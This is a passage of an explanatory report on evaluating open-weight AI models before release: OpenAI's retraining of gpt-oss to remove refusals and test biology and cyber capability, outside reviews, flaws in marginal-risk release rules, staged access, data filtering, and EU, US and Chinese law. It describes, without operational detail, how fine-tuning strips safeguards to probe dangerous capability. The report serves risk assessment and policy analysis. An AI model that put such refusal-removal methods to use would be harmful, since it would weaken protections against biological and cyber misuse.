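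Retraining did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no hidden ability for retraining to uncover. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Neither model completed any of five attacks on simulated networks unaided. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most 4 points.

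The researchers also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an attacker targeting a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers, so the result did not stay reassuring for long. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten runs.

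### From scores to a decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model didn't reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also thought releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in dangerous biology, though it accepted that the release might add a little. These findings contributed to its decision to publish.

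Outsiders can't check whether the model reached the High threshold, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly where that threshold lies. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out all but one, which was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them.

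The exact threshold matters for a model this close to it. On OpenAI's earlier set of four biology tests, o3 beat the experts on three and fell short only at finding errors in published protocols. A single test could therefore have made the difference between High and not High, although o3 also fell short on the newer test with unpublished protocols. OpenAI received a recommendation to drop the published-protocol test because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

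Reviewers could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. It says it changed none of its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

METR also mentions a danger that the study left out. A biology company might spend heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the result. An attacker could download that version without paying for the retraining, so a million-dollar budget isn't really an upper limit on what an attacker can use.

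Even with these gaps, the study is far more informative than a refusal rate. It measured the right thing and reports enough detail for critics to identify what is missing.

### The moving bar

At first, OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally did better. While the work was still going on, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. These releases from two other companies lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

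For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's approach "a moving target". They also object that it depends on a company's internal framework and has no external oversight. They add that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Their complaint about oversight is slightly overstated given the outside reviews, but no reviewer could have stopped the release.

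Suppose that a rule allows any release that exceeds the best existing open model by no more than 5% on some measure of dangerous capability. If every release uses the full allowance, the level after *n* releases is

level = starting level × 1.05ⁿ

A limit of 5% per release still lets capability rise by 63% after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and more than double after 15. The 2024 framework for assessing marginal risk has the same weakness if people use it as a rule for release, though its creators said it couldn't be used that way.

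Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several percentage points wide. If each new model is two points better than the last, a developer could honestly report no detectable difference at every release, even though the improvement would total 20 points after ten releases.

OpenAI warns that a series of releases could gradually push open models to High or beyond without any obvious jump, and says that developers should also consider absolute risk. It did so itself by also requiring gpt-oss to stay below High. Such a ceiling stops the 5% steps from adding up forever, but only if its definition stays fixed and other developers follow it too.

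Another solution is to fix the baseline for a year. A developer could compare each new model with the best open model available on, say, 1 January, and allow a total rise of 10% for the year. If two releases in a row each raised the level by 5%, the second would be 10.25% above the baseline and would fail. The limit would still rise each January, but people would have to decide on the increase openly.

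The usual reply is that withholding one model changes little while others keep publishing. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* says that open-weight models with frontier capabilities arrive weekly. If one of the ten developers in the example holds back and the other nine publish, the level rises by 55% instead of 63%. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, so someone else may soon publish a model comparable to the one the cautious developer withheld.

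This argument is good for a developer whose model is barely ahead of its rivals, but much weaker for one with a large lead. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers could have had an open model of that ability more than four months before they got one with GLM-5.3. All ten developers can also make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the rise is 63% after all. That seems to mean that limits are still useful but have to apply to everyone.

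The bar set by existing open models matters less once open models reach a level that is dangerous in itself. OpenAI expects that even small open models may reach the High capability level if progress continues at a similar pace. It says that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop people from retraining a model for certain tasks. Without such methods, OpenAI would have to stop publishing these models under its own rule, even if a rival had already published an equally dangerous one.

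### RAND's proportional evaluation

A limit that applies to everyone would require everyone to run tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests don't account for the particular risks of open weights because the tests were designed largely for closed models. They propose four requirements for "proportional evaluation", called PE1 to PE4.

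Proportionality is a wider idea in AI regulation. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) say that tests should provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers. For an open-weight model, this could mean basing the amount of testing on how dangerous the model might become. A small model far below any danger threshold might need only a quick check with its refusals removed, while a model near one would need something like OpenAI's full retraining.

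Paskov and colleagues then reviewed how developers had tested open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Of 37 model families, one met all four requirements, most met none, and the rest (at most 17) met some.

That is a poor record, though the count gives every model family equal weight. Skipping demanding tests matters little for a weak model but a great deal for GLM-5.2. Outsiders also can't credit a company for tests it keeps private, but those tests don't help anyone else decide whether a release was reasonable.

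Cost is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI can easily spend a million dollars attacking its own model, but a start-up would struggle to. A public institute could do the retraining for several developers, which would also allow the fair comparison that OpenAI couldn't make.

Testing the copies that other people modify is even harder. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules, and that retraining thousands of models to test them would take a lot of computing. They suggest combining large-scale testing with ways to trace where a model came from. If testers knew that 500 altered copies came from the same original, they could concentrate on the original and the few copies that someone had substantially retrained.

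### Options between open and closed

A developer that finds a worrying result has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions before release, and some weights eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes.

The simplest option is to delay the release. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A delay helps only if someone uses it to test the model or fix the systems it can attack, and two weeks is short for either. NTIA's report cites the view that substantial research on a model's effects on society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

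With staged access, the developer starts with a small group of users and widens it if nothing goes wrong. It matters a great deal whether those users get the weights or only a hosted version. Suppose that 20 organisations receive the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 200 organisations it is 87%. If the developer hosts the model instead, the weights stay in one place and the developer can still revoke access, but users lose much of what attracts them to open weights.

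Licences can also restrict what people do with a model, but they do little to stop attackers. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used even though the licence prohibited it.

Filtering the training data can be more durable than refusal training, but partial filtering may have no effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used about half as much of several biology datasets as it otherwise would have. After training both gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, OpenAI found that they did about equally well on biology, even though o4-mini had no such reduction. OpenAI sees a possible advantage, since an attacker who restored the missing data might not gain much either. That would not be very reassuring if the model had already learned most of what the data could teach it. *Deep Ignorance* got much better results by removing nearly everything on the subject.

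A developer can also leave out a whole ability. OpenAI notes that gpt-oss works only with text, which limits its use for laboratory work that depends on visual information. This protection is modest because a user could have another model describe the images. Publishing a weaker model and keeping the strongest one closed is more effective. OpenAI did this too, as gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but the protection lasts only until another developer publishes a better model.

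### What the law requires

The European Union has the strictest rules of the three largest AI powers. Its AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Mougán and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models have had to evaluate them since August 2025.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against hackers. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

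A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that nobody can easily monitor an open-weight model after release, and focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings for people who build on the model. Neither the Act nor the code sets a fixed level of dangerous ability above which a developer must keep the weights private. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

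The United States has no federal requirement to test an open-weight model before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The order formally imposes no obligations on developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government may get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*).

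In August, officials exempted open-weight models from this voluntary system. The exemption appears to cover both Chinese models and American ones from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). It may not last, because officials told companies that they were considering including open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Xinhua reports that an open-weight model might face review after a breakthrough in its abilities. The public can't check the details, because the White House finalised the framework in August but hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

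Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, opposes binding rules because he thinks they would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government completed them, The Straits Times reports. Rules that list particular models or test scores could well become obsolete that quickly. A requirement to test what a model can do after someone has retrained it would probably stay useful much longer, since it doesn't depend on which model is strongest.

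China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, date from 2023 and cover both open and closed models. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the measures dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced models. The measures regulate services, so they probably affect the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai hosts more than the copies people abroad run themselves.
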